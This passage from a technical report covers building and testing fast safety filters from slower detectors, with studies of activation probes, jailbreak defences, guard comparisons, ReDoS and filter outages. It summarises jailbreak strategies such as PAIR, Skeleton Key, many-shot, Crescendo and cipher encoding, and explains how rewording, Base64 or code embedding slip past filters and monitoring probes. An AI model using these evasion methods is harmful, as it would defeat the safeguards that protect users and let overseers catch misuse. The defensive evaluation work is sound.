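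Companies also use probes to watch for a model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews what the probes find.

### Can a student beat the model it replaces?

Replacing a slow model with a student doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. The student learns from its teacher's labels, and the teacher doesn't have to be the model that would otherwise monitor live traffic. It can work offline and spend far more time on each case than a live monitor could.

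Alfano and colleagues used an LLM as the teacher for the Iris Cyber Probe, published in November 2026. The LLM divided recorded conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then judged each chunk over several calls, using a fixed set of policy questions. If an answer was uncertain, the procedure moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk received a label only if every remaining path led to the same verdict.

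The researchers trained the probe on about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. At each token, the probe reduces 5,120 activations from one layer to 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation. They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large model that judged each chunk in a single call. They set both detectors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

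| Test result | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

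The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a conversation, but only slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm somewhere. Some of its advantage on chunks came from flagging more of them, but it still led on a measure of recall across all false positive rates up to 10%. The probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

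The classifier's ability to locate harm depended on how detailed its labels were. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same design with one label per conversation, its score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score for recognising harmful conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. A company may therefore need less detailed labels to block whole conversations than to stop a particular action.

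The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels. If that procedure had a consistent bias, the probe could learn it and be scored as correct for repeating it, while Kimi K3 would be scored as wrong for disagreeing. On the isolated requests, which came from an outside benchmark called CyberSecEval, Kimi K3 and two other LLMs did better than the probe at low false positive rates. But those requests were also shorter and simpler than the long sessions in the probe's training data, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from biased labels.

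The student can therefore outperform a slow model that makes one quick judgment. It is harder to tell whether it can outperform its own teacher, because the test counts every disagreement with the teacher as an error. In conversations that contained harm somewhere, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, which hints that the student is sometimes right when the teacher is wrong. Independent experts would have to label a test set to settle the question.

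The variety of the training data mattered as well as its quality. A probe trained only on the researchers' automated attacks scored 0.698 on conversations from real deployments and outside vendors. Training on a similar number of chunks drawn from all these sources raised the score to 0.836 and barely changed performance on the automated attacks. The Iris probe was still improving at a million chunks, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their data. A very simple classifier may be unable to use all the verdicts a slow detector can supply.

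Each probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, so a company that changes models needs a new probe. It could keep the teacher's old labels, though, and run the labeled conversations through the new model to get its activations. Alfano and colleagues trained partly on conversations that other models had produced, running the recorded text through their own model in the same way.

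## Testing the filter and measuring what the conversion lost

A filter's score depends heavily on which cases the engineer tests it on. The regex for the mailbox email matches the message the engineer based it on but misses the reworded copy. For a useful test, the engineer therefore runs the filter and the slow detector on the same items, sorts the harmful items into four groups and reports the results for each group separately.

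| Group | Example for the mailbox filter | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to build the filter | The emails the engineer worked from | A bug in the filter |
| Unseen cases of the same attack | Later copies from the same campaign | The filter relies on details of the first copies |
| Unseen variants | The same trick in new wording | The filter relies on wording |
| New attack families | Fake voicemail notices | The filter covers only the attacks it was built from |

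A low score in the last group isn't always a problem. A rule for one phishing campaign only needs to stop that campaign, but a classifier meant to screen all mail should score higher there.

The slow detector has to judge the same items because variants can be harder for it too. Suppose the filter's recall falls from 95% on unseen copies to 60% on variants, while the slow detector's falls from 97% to 92%. The filter lost 35 points and the slow detector only 5, so most of the filter's drop comes from the conversion. If the slow detector's recall had instead fallen to 62%, the variants would be hard for both, or some of them might no longer be harmful.

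A model can write the variants, but it may leave traces in the text that affect a filter's score. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used a Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests for a test of safety filters. Another Mistral model, tested as a filter, caught 97% of the harmful requests and came first by a wide margin. After a different model paraphrased the synthetic requests, the Mistral filter's score dropped to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Test variants should therefore come from a different model than the one that wrote the filter's training examples.

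### Why a random split isn't enough

Many teams hold out a random sample of their cases for testing. This mostly measures performance on unseen cases of the same attacks, because each source contributes to both the held-out cases and the rest.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much testing on a random split can overstate a probe's performance. Fomin trained activation probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, then tested them on randomly chosen prompts and on a whole dataset left out of training. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) was 0.996 with the random split and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

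The drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. It also varied between models. On a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of attacks it had never trained on, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

Part of the problem may be that a classifier can recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them would be enough to tell whether a prompt was harmful. But the gap also appeared on datasets that contained both kinds, and removing the features that seemed most tied to particular datasets barely changed the result.

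For the mailbox filter, the engineer should put all the emails from one campaign in either the training set or the test set, and test on campaigns that started after the training emails arrived.

### Agreement and recall

*Agreement* is the share of items on which the filter and the slow detector give the same verdict. Recall compares the filter with the truth, so someone has to establish which items really are harmful. Suppose a test contains 1,000 emails, 100 of them phishing. The model catches 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags 10 harmless emails. Three filters might score as follows:

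| Filter | Phishing caught | Harmless emails flagged | Agreement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats all the model's verdicts | 70 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Catches 60 of the model's 70, plus 25 that the model missed | 85 | 0 | 95.5% | 85% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 92% | 0% |

The useless filter reaches 92% agreement with the model because most emails are harmless and the model also lets most of those through. The filter with the best recall agrees with the model less than a perfect copy does, partly because it corrects some of the model's mistakes.

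To isolate what the conversion lost, the engineer can look only at the 70 harmful emails that the model caught. The filter with 85% recall misses 10 of them, so the conversion lost 14% of the model's correct detections.

A reviewer can save time by starting with the emails on which the filter and the model disagree, which number 45 for the same filter. These don't include the 5 phishing emails that both let through. To find those, the reviewer also has to read a random sample of the emails that both classified as harmless.

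Agreement also depends on how the engineer words the model's instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four differently worded instructions for judging prompts. On one type of prompt injection, its recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. An engineer who changes the instructions between two tests could therefore mistake a change in the model's judgments for a change in the filter.

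### Rapid Response

In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, directly compared several ways of turning a few detected jailbreaks into a defence. They used six attack strategies, each with an altered version that the defences had not been built from:

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model keeps rewriting the request until it works | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
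| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the chatbot to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it how to begin its answer |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Uses Morse code |

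The researchers gave each defence at least one successful example of every attack strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy as extra material for building the defence.

The researchers tested five defences. The first was a regex filter, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each attack and revised it up to four times if it missed the attack or matched a harmless prompt. The filter blocked any prompt that matched at least one pattern. For the second defence, they further trained Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, on the new attacks. The third was a logistic regression on each prompt's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The fourth showed Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, and the fifth added a reminder of ethical principles to the user's message.

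Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and the regex filter cut it by a factor of more than 15. On the altered versions, the retrained classifier still cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15, but the regex filter and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect. For instance, a pattern that matches a long series of character codes won't match Morse code.

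The retrained classifier also gained the most from the extra attacks. Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded against it when it was trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it was trained on 1,000 more per strategy. The extra attacks cut the success rate against the regex filter by only about half. Adding patterns helps a regex filter cover more attacks, but a classifier can also learn what the attacks have in common. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak defences, likewise found that rules take little compute and are transparent, but that trained models generalise better to new attacks.

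These success rates don't directly measure recall, because an attack also fails if it gets past the filter but the chatbot refuses. The researchers used another language model to classify which attacks had succeeded, and they didn't test a wholly new attack strategy. All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though the retrained classifier did so only slightly. Its false-alarm rate might be higher on other users' requests, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection that the researchers had used to train it.

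### A later test on production traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's filter is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Between April and June 2026, the company retrained it for a series of new threats, each time adding training examples written by larger models. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on real traffic for six of these threats. For the three that were jailbreak techniques, they also tested attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers. All scores are out of 100.

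| Threat | Production traffic, before / after retraining | Reproduced attacks, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 / 96.7 | 74.8 / 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 / 98.4 | 88.6 / 98.0 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 68.7 / 97.0 | 77.3 / 92.4 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 / 99.0 | |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 70.0 / 99.2 | |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 / 98.6 | |

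The retrained filter scored only 0.5 to 4.6 points lower on the reproduced attacks than on Sangfor's own traffic, so it had learned more than the quirks of that traffic. Training on one threat helped much less with the others. Training the filter to handle classical Chinese raised its score on territorial misinformation only from 21.6 to 24.6. Training on five other threats raised its score on requests in mathematical symbols from 58.0 to 68.7, far below the 97.0 it reached after training on such requests.

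The low starting scores exaggerate how badly the filter handles new threats in general, because Sangfor chose threats that were already getting past it.

### What a single score can hide

F1 doesn't show whether a filter mostly flags harmless prompts or misses harmful ones. Sangfor's original filter scored 84.1 on role-play even though it flagged 67% of the harmless role-play prompts. On gambling it scored 52.4 and mostly missed harmful requests, catching only 43% of them. An engineer would have to fix these two problems in opposite ways.

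Sublime Security's evaluation of its rule-writing system, ADÉ, raises a similar issue. Besides accuracy, Bertiger and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could evade each rule and how much the rule cost to write. Their accuracy score rewards a rule for being right and for finding malicious emails that none of the company's other rules caught:

score = ½ × (malicious emails flagged / all emails flagged + malicious emails only this rule flagged / all emails flagged)

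They compared ADÉ's rules with human-written ones for eleven attacks:

| Attack | Human rule: caught / false alarms / score | ADÉ's rule: caught / false alarms / score |
|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 / 0.83 | 6 / 0 / 0.92 |
| Fake Coinbase email | 33 / 2 / 0.91 | 116 / 16 / 0.72 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 / 0.75 | 35 / 0 / 0.56 |
| Script hidden in an attached image | 276 / 0 / 1.00 | 239 / 0 / 1.00 |
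| All eleven attacks | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 |

ADÉ's voicemail rule has the better score even though it caught far fewer emails. For Coinbase, ADÉ's rule caught more than three times as many emails but scored lower. The formula divides by the number of emails flagged, so missed emails don't lower the score. Over all eleven attacks, about 98% of the flags from each set of rules were correct, but ADÉ's rules made less than a quarter as many correct detections.

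Bertiger and colleagues left out recall because nobody had a list of the emails that each rule should have caught. The human-written rule provides a rough substitute, since any email that it correctly flagged but ADÉ's rule missed is one that ADÉ's rule should have caught. People had submitted the emails to the company for analysis, so the false-alarm counts don't show how the rules would perform on ordinary mail.

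The second measure, brittleness, runs from 0 to 100. It counts features of the rule's text. Exact matches raise the score, while checks on behaviour and approximate matches lower it. ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1 and the human-written ones 68.8. For the voicemail attack, ADÉ's rule scored as slightly less brittle than the human-written rule, even though it caught so few of the emails. A rule can avoid obviously fragile matches and still be too narrow because it combines too many conditions. Testing rules on actual variants would be more informative, and Bertiger and colleagues plan to do so.

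The third measure was cost. ADÉ needed one to three attempts to write a valid rule, costing a total of $1.51 to $5.13 per rule. At those prices, a company could afford to have ADÉ write several rules for an attack and keep the one that does best on variants.

### Specialised guards and general models

*Guards* are filters that companies sell or publish for screening chatbot traffic. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared several guards with general models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The tests used plain requests and the same kinds of requests disguised with jailbreaks. The best-scoring guard, NeMo, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, given a more elaborate instruction.

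| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, judging by the paper's more detailed results, so this report corrects the headings.

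LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests made without a jailbreak. According to the accompanying blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some guards flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The overall ranking left out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so it did not penalise this mistake.

The comparison put Prompt Guard and LLM Guard at a disadvantage because they are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, and a plain question about bombs contains neither. The researchers replied that a company deploying a filter needs protection from plain harmful questions as well as from these attacks. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it helped sort the test prompts, although people checked the harmful ones.

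By 2026 the picture had changed. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 guards and general models, running most guards only on the task they were designed for. The table shows a leading system of each type for three of the tasks:

| Task | Specialised guard: caught / harmless flagged | General model: caught / harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B: 94.9% / 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5% / 0.3% |
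| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3% / 81.9% | GPT-5.2: 90.5% / 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard: 92.1% / 0.3% | At most 69.2% caught |

On plain requests, the best guard matched the best general models and was nearly four times as fast as gpt-oss-120b. On jailbreaks, every specialised detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. The guards led on prompt injection, perhaps partly because the researchers asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection.

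These guards were not all built from the models they were compared with, so the results don't measure the loss from any particular conversion. They do suggest that a small filter can match a large model on stable, clearly defined categories, and that it has more trouble when harmful and harmless requests are disguised in the same way.

### Sorting the losses by cause

An overall recall figure doesn't tell the engineer what to fix. Five kinds of loss need different tests:

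| What can get lost | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Context | Keep the item's text the same but change its surroundings |
| Intent | Put a harmless request into the form of an attack |
| Meaning under rewording | Keep the harmful request but change its wording or encoding |
| Explanation | Ask a reviewer to judge a block from the filter's output alone |
| The ability to say "uncertain" | Test borderline cases separately |

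*Context* is missing when the filter doesn't receive information that the verdict depends on. In Fomin's study, two text classifiers couldn't take in descriptions of an AI agent's tools, so Fomin couldn't test them on attacks hidden in the tools' output. The engineer can check for this loss by giving the slow detector only what the filter receives. If the detector then misses the mailbox email because it no longer has the link, a better text pattern won't help. If it still catches the email, the problem is how the filter uses the text.

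A filter loses *intent* when it reacts to the form of a request and ignores what the person wants. Lakera Guard's 81.9% false positive rate was measured on harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues put into jailbreak form or took from other collections. Whether those flags count as mistakes depends on the filter's purpose. A company that wants to know who is trying jailbreaks might welcome them, so the engineer has to decide what counts as harmful before anyone labels the test set.

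*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested *rewording* by disguising each of 100 harmful requests in three ways, so that only the form changed. Llama Guard, with eight billion parameters, caught 72% of the original requests. It caught 50% when a template split the request into pieces for the chatbot to join, 20% when the request was embedded in program code, and 12% when it was encoded in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

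Conversion can lose the explanation for a verdict even if every verdict stays the same. A regex shows which words matched but not why they were suspicious, and a classifier may give only a number. Ming and colleagues trained their filter to also write a justification, so that staff could read it next to each alert. But the filter's first token is the verdict and the justification comes afterwards, so the justification may help a reviewer without showing what caused the verdict.

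Listing a classifier's most influential features has a similar weakness. When Fomin gave less weight to features that were useful only for particular training datasets, the top 20 features changed for 98% of the prompts tested. Some of the original lists therefore reflected quirks of the data.

The last loss happens when a filter must either block or allow every case. A third option avoids this. Trident's rules, for example, can return "uncertain" and pass the file to Gemini, and Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial" when it is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Waibl and colleagues measured a 0.0% false positive rate for Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" as harmful. But their test set left out borderline requests, so we don't know how many of those the filter would block. A company that wants to use the third label should test borderline requests and check how often people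 agree with the filter when it labels a prompt safe or harmful.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on n randomly chosen harmless items. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, and it also applies to missed attacks. If a filter catches all 30 variants in a test, it could still miss about 10% of such variants.

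Each rule that Trident kept matched none of 7,006 harmless files. For a single rule chosen in advance, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 3/7,006, or 0.043%. At that upper bound, a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get about 430 false alarms a day from that one rule.

The test is good at removing very bad rules but much less good at removing slightly bad ones:

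| True false positive rate of a rule | Chance of no matches in 7,006 files |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% |

If an engineer tested 1,000 rules that each wrongly flag one harmless file in 10,000, about 500 would pass. Together, those 500 would flag up to 5% of harmless files, depending on how often they flagged the same ones. In general, the combined false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. For Trident's 8,648 rules, adding up the bounds of 0.043% gives about 370%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the combined rate. The regex filter in *Rapid Response* has the same weakness, because it can contain thousands of patterns and blocks a prompt if any one of them matches.

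The rule of three does not give a valid bound for the whole collection, because the researchers picked the 8,648 rules for having no matches in the same 7,006 files. The absence of matches would suggest a combined rate below 0.043%, but Saul and colleagues measured 1.6% in later months, about 37 times as high, and the rate approached 3.5% in the worst month. The arrival of new software is another reason the bound fails.

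The engineer therefore needs a second benign collection that wasn't used to choose the rules, and should test all the rules on it together. If no rule matches any of 3,000 fresh, randomly chosen files, the combined false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. Guaranteeing the same limit by testing each rule separately would take about 26 million files. If the engineer drops rules that cause false alarms in the second collection, that collection has also been used to choose the rules, and the final measurement needs a third.

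## Running the filter on live traffic without causing outages

While a filter only records its verdicts, its mistakes affect only the security team. Once it can block, every item has to wait for a verdict, and the filter's faults affect users. It may block something harmless, run so slowly that traffic backs up, or crash and stop traffic. Offline tests on the benign collection check for wrong blocks but can easily miss slowness and crashes.

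### Why a regex can take hours

A *regex engine* is the program that searches text for a regex. Many engines use *backtracking*, which means they try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if that fails, go back and try another. Usually they soon find a match or run out of options, but some patterns create an enormous number of them.

Take `^(a+)+$`. Here `a+` means one or more a's, the outer `+` allows one or more such groups, and `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the text. The pattern matches any text made up entirely of a's, so it can't match `aaa!`. A backtracking engine discovers this only after trying every way to group the a's:

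`aaa`, `aa|a`, `a|aa`, `a|a|a`, `aa`, `a|a`, `a`

That makes seven attempts for three a's. A string of n a's takes 2^n − 1 attempts, so each added character roughly doubles the work. Twenty a's take about a million attempts, and thirty take about a billion.

Measured times follow the same curve. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) examined a search feature, written by an LLM, that ran whatever regex a user typed. The test used strings of a's with an exclamation mark at the end:

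| Number of a's | Matching time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 milliseconds |
| 25 | 208 milliseconds |
| 30 | 6,655 milliseconds |

Five more characters multiplied the time by 32, which is 2^5. At that rate, 40 characters would take almost two hours.

An engineer might write `^([a-z]+-?)+\.example$` to catch links such as `secure-mailbox-login.example`. Because the hyphen is optional, the engine can group a long run of letters in as many ways as with `(a+)+`, and an address with 30 letters and a different ending could take it seconds to reject. The pattern `^[a-z]+(-[a-z]+)*\.example$` avoids the problem because a new group can start only after a hyphen.

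An engine built on a *finite automaton* avoids this backtracking for every pattern. It turns the pattern into a set of states, each representing a point the match could have reached, and reads the text once, tracking every state that is still possible. After three a's, all the groupings of `aaa` lead to the same position, ready for another a or the end of the text, so the engine tracks them together. None of the possible states allows the exclamation mark that follows, so the search ends there. For a pattern with m states and a text of n characters, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to m × n. Ken Thompson published the method in 1968.

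These engines leave out some features, mainly *backreferences*, which require one part of the text to repeat an earlier part. Without them, an engineer who wants to check that a link contains the recipient's own address would have to write separate code. Backreferences can slow matching in engines that allow them, and *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) identified three kinds of pattern in which this happens.

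Attackers can deliberately send text that the filter is slow to process, an attack called *regular expression denial of service* (ReDoS). If each email takes 6.7 seconds to process, three such emails a second would occupy about 20 processor cores.

It is hard to say how often regexes written by language models have this fault. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) ran every regex in a collection of ChatGPT-written programs through four detection tools, but describes its count as probably too high. A slow regex is harmless if attackers can't choose the text, if the engine doesn't backtrack, or if a time limit stops it. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) compared five detection tools on three sets of regexes and found that they often gave different results for the same regex, so any rate depends heavily on the choice of tool.

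Attackers always choose the text that a filter reads, though. Engineers also can't count on the model to warn them about slow patterns. Only two of the English-language conversations in *WildCode Revisited* mentioned ReDoS, and neither mention was about writing secure code. In a filter with thousands of patterns, like the one in *Rapid Response*, one slow pattern would delay every prompt. Engineers should therefore time each pattern on long text that almost matches it. Trident's limit of five minutes per rule is fine for offline analysis, but a mail server may have only a few milliseconds.

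### McAfee, April 2010

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a signature file, DAT 5958, that treated a vital Windows file as a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) identified the Windows file as `svchost.exe` on Windows XP Service Pack 3. Bruneau's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (2010) reported that affected machines restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. The corrected signature file, DAT 5959, therefore couldn't simply reach them over the network.

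McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 1% of its enterprise customers, but Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites reports of 50,000 PCs restarting at one multinational. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* warned that machines could still be affected weeks or months later.

McAfee told customers that its tests had not covered XP Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business antivirus program. 404 Tech Support (2010), reporting on a presentation by the company, says this happened because an engineer had changed the test environment to match a defence customer's and nobody had changed it back. Installing the update on one ordinary XP Service Pack 3 machine would have revealed the fault. A ban on quarantining files that Windows needs would have prevented the damage even without that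 test.

### Cloudflare, July 2019

Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and checks it for attacks. On July 2, 2019, an engineer released a rule whose regex contained, in simplified form, `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, then any text again, then an equals sign and more text. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) found that a backtracking engine takes 4,067 steps to establish that 20 x's don't match. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the length, so 2,000 x's would take about 3 billion.

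Cloudflare released the rule at 13:42 UTC, and it reached the whole network within seconds. Processors ran at almost full load, and at the worst point Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic. Engineers had trouble switching the rules off because the login to their control panel ran through the same failing network. They did so at 14:07, and traffic recovered by 14:09.

The engineer had set the rule to log matches without blocking anything, but a regex takes just as long to run either way. Cloudflare's tests sent the rule large numbers of harmful and harmless requests and checked its verdicts, but did not measure how much processor time it used. That measurement would have caught the fault. A limit on processor time would also have contained it, but engineers had accidentally removed the limit a few weeks earlier in a change meant to reduce the system's processor use.

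### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces such a crash to a set of detection patterns that could test 21 input values when Falcon supplied only 20.

This did no harm for months because every pattern accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never looked it up. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a particular value there. Falcon read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that validated new patterns had missed the error because it was also written for 21 inputs.

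Like Cloudflare's rule, CrowdStrike's update was only supposed to collect information. The company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into restart loops, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported. Getting about 99% of Falcon's usual Windows installations back online took until July 29.

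Loading the finished file into Falcon on one Windows machine would very probably have caught the fault. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company skipped those stages for new patterns because it treated them as data.

### Similar failures in 2025 and 2026

Small classifiers can fail in the same way. Cloudflare uses one to estimate whether a request comes from a bot, and every few minutes it sends out a new file listing the classifier's features. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The software normally used about 60 features, and it crashed when the new file exceeded its limit of 200. Cloudflare (2025) dates the main disruption from about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC and calls it the company's worst outage since 2019. Checking the file's size before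 release would have prevented the outage.

An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked human visitors. A filter that can't compute a score should return an error, because a placeholder score looks the same as a computed one.

In April 2026, Microsoft made a mistake similar to McAfee's when an update to its antivirus program, Defender, flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (2026) reports that Microsoft had added the detection quickly, after attackers misused other DigiCert certificates, and had made it too broad. Defender deleted the trusted certificates on some machines, and some organisations mistook the alerts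 for real infections and rebuilt their systems. In September, Defender also flagged ordinary Google links as malware, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026).

### Reading the item as its recipient will

A filter processes an item before the recipient's program does. If the two interpret it differently, the filter may check text that the recipient never sees, or miss text that the recipient does see. For instance, formatting codes in the middle of the word "mailbox" are invisible to someone reading the email, but they break up the string that a regex is meant to match.

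The filter should decode each item the same way the recipient's program does before looking for patterns. Alternatively, it can pass on only the decoded version, so that both programs work from the same text. Items it can't decode need a slower check, since letting them through would give attackers an easy way around the filter.

The filter also has to read as much of the item as the recipient's program does. In December 2025, Cloudflare's filter checked only the first 128 kilobytes of a web request's body, while applications built with the web framework Next.js accepted up to 1 megabyte by default. The filter could have missed an attack placed after the part it checked. Cloudflare raised its limit to 1 megabyte while defending customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, which Next.js is built on. Longer inputs also make slow regexes more dangerous. With eight times as much text,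 an automaton needs about eight times as many steps, but a backtracking engine running the 2019 pattern could need about 512 times as many.

The change led to another outage. An internal tool for testing rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off on December 5 with a *kill switch*, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered an old bug. Cloudflare returned errors for about 25 minutes to customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic, according to its post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025).

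### A release procedure

For the mailbox rule, a release that guards against these failures might look like this:

| Stage | Shortest duration | Withdraw automatically if |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines, one for each supported setup | 10 minutes | Anything crashes or an email takes more than 10 milliseconds |
| Log-only on 1% of mail | 1 hour | Delays or processor use rise |
| Log-only on all mail | 1 day | The rule matches far more mail than expected |
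| Blocking on 1% of mail | 1 hour | Releases from quarantine or complaints rise |
| Blocking on 10%, then on all mail | 1 hour at 10% | Any of the above |

A rule that only logs its matches can still bring down the servers, as Cloudflare found, so it starts on a small share of mail. It then has to run on much more mail to measure false alarms. If the rule wrongly flags one harmless email in 100,000 at a provider with 10 million emails a day, running it on 1% of the mail would produce about one false alarm a day, with a 37% chance of none. Running it on all the mail would produce about 100. Someone still has to read a sample of the matches, because a large number of matches may only mean that the campaign is large.

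Blocking needs its own small-scale stage because it runs code that logging doesn't. McAfee's customers' machines failed because the program quarantined a file it had falsely detected. The false detection alone would have done little harm.

The first machines to receive an update also have to resemble the rest. If a setup runs on 1% of machines, by the rule of three a company needs about 300 randomly chosen machines to be 95% sure of including at least one with that setup. Choosing one machine for each setup takes fewer machines, but the company needs a complete list of setups.

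Rollback should be automatic, because people take time to agree on the cause of an outage. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the system kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically when monitoring detects trouble. Each team specifies in advance which measurements count as failure.

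Engineers have to keep the previous version of the filter ready to deploy. In 2019, Cloudflare's rollback plan instead required building the whole set of rules twice. Engineers also need a way to roll back that still works when the filter fails, and they should test it before an emergency. A crashed machine can't report its own crash, so monitoring should treat a sudden drop in the number of reports as a failure.

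Every rule also needs an owner and an expiry date. The owner chooses the limits that trigger a rollback and answers complaints about wrong blocks. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare's staff had to inspect 3,868 rules by hand, which is much harder if nobody remembers what a rule was for. On its expiry date, the mailbox rule could return to log-only mode unless its owner renews it. Its recent matches would help the owner decide whether to retire it.

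### When the filter itself fails

Someone has to decide in advance what happens to traffic when the filter stops working. Cloudflare now tries first to *fail stale*, which means continuing with the last version that worked. If there is none, the filter can *fail open* and let everything through, or *fail closed* and block everything.

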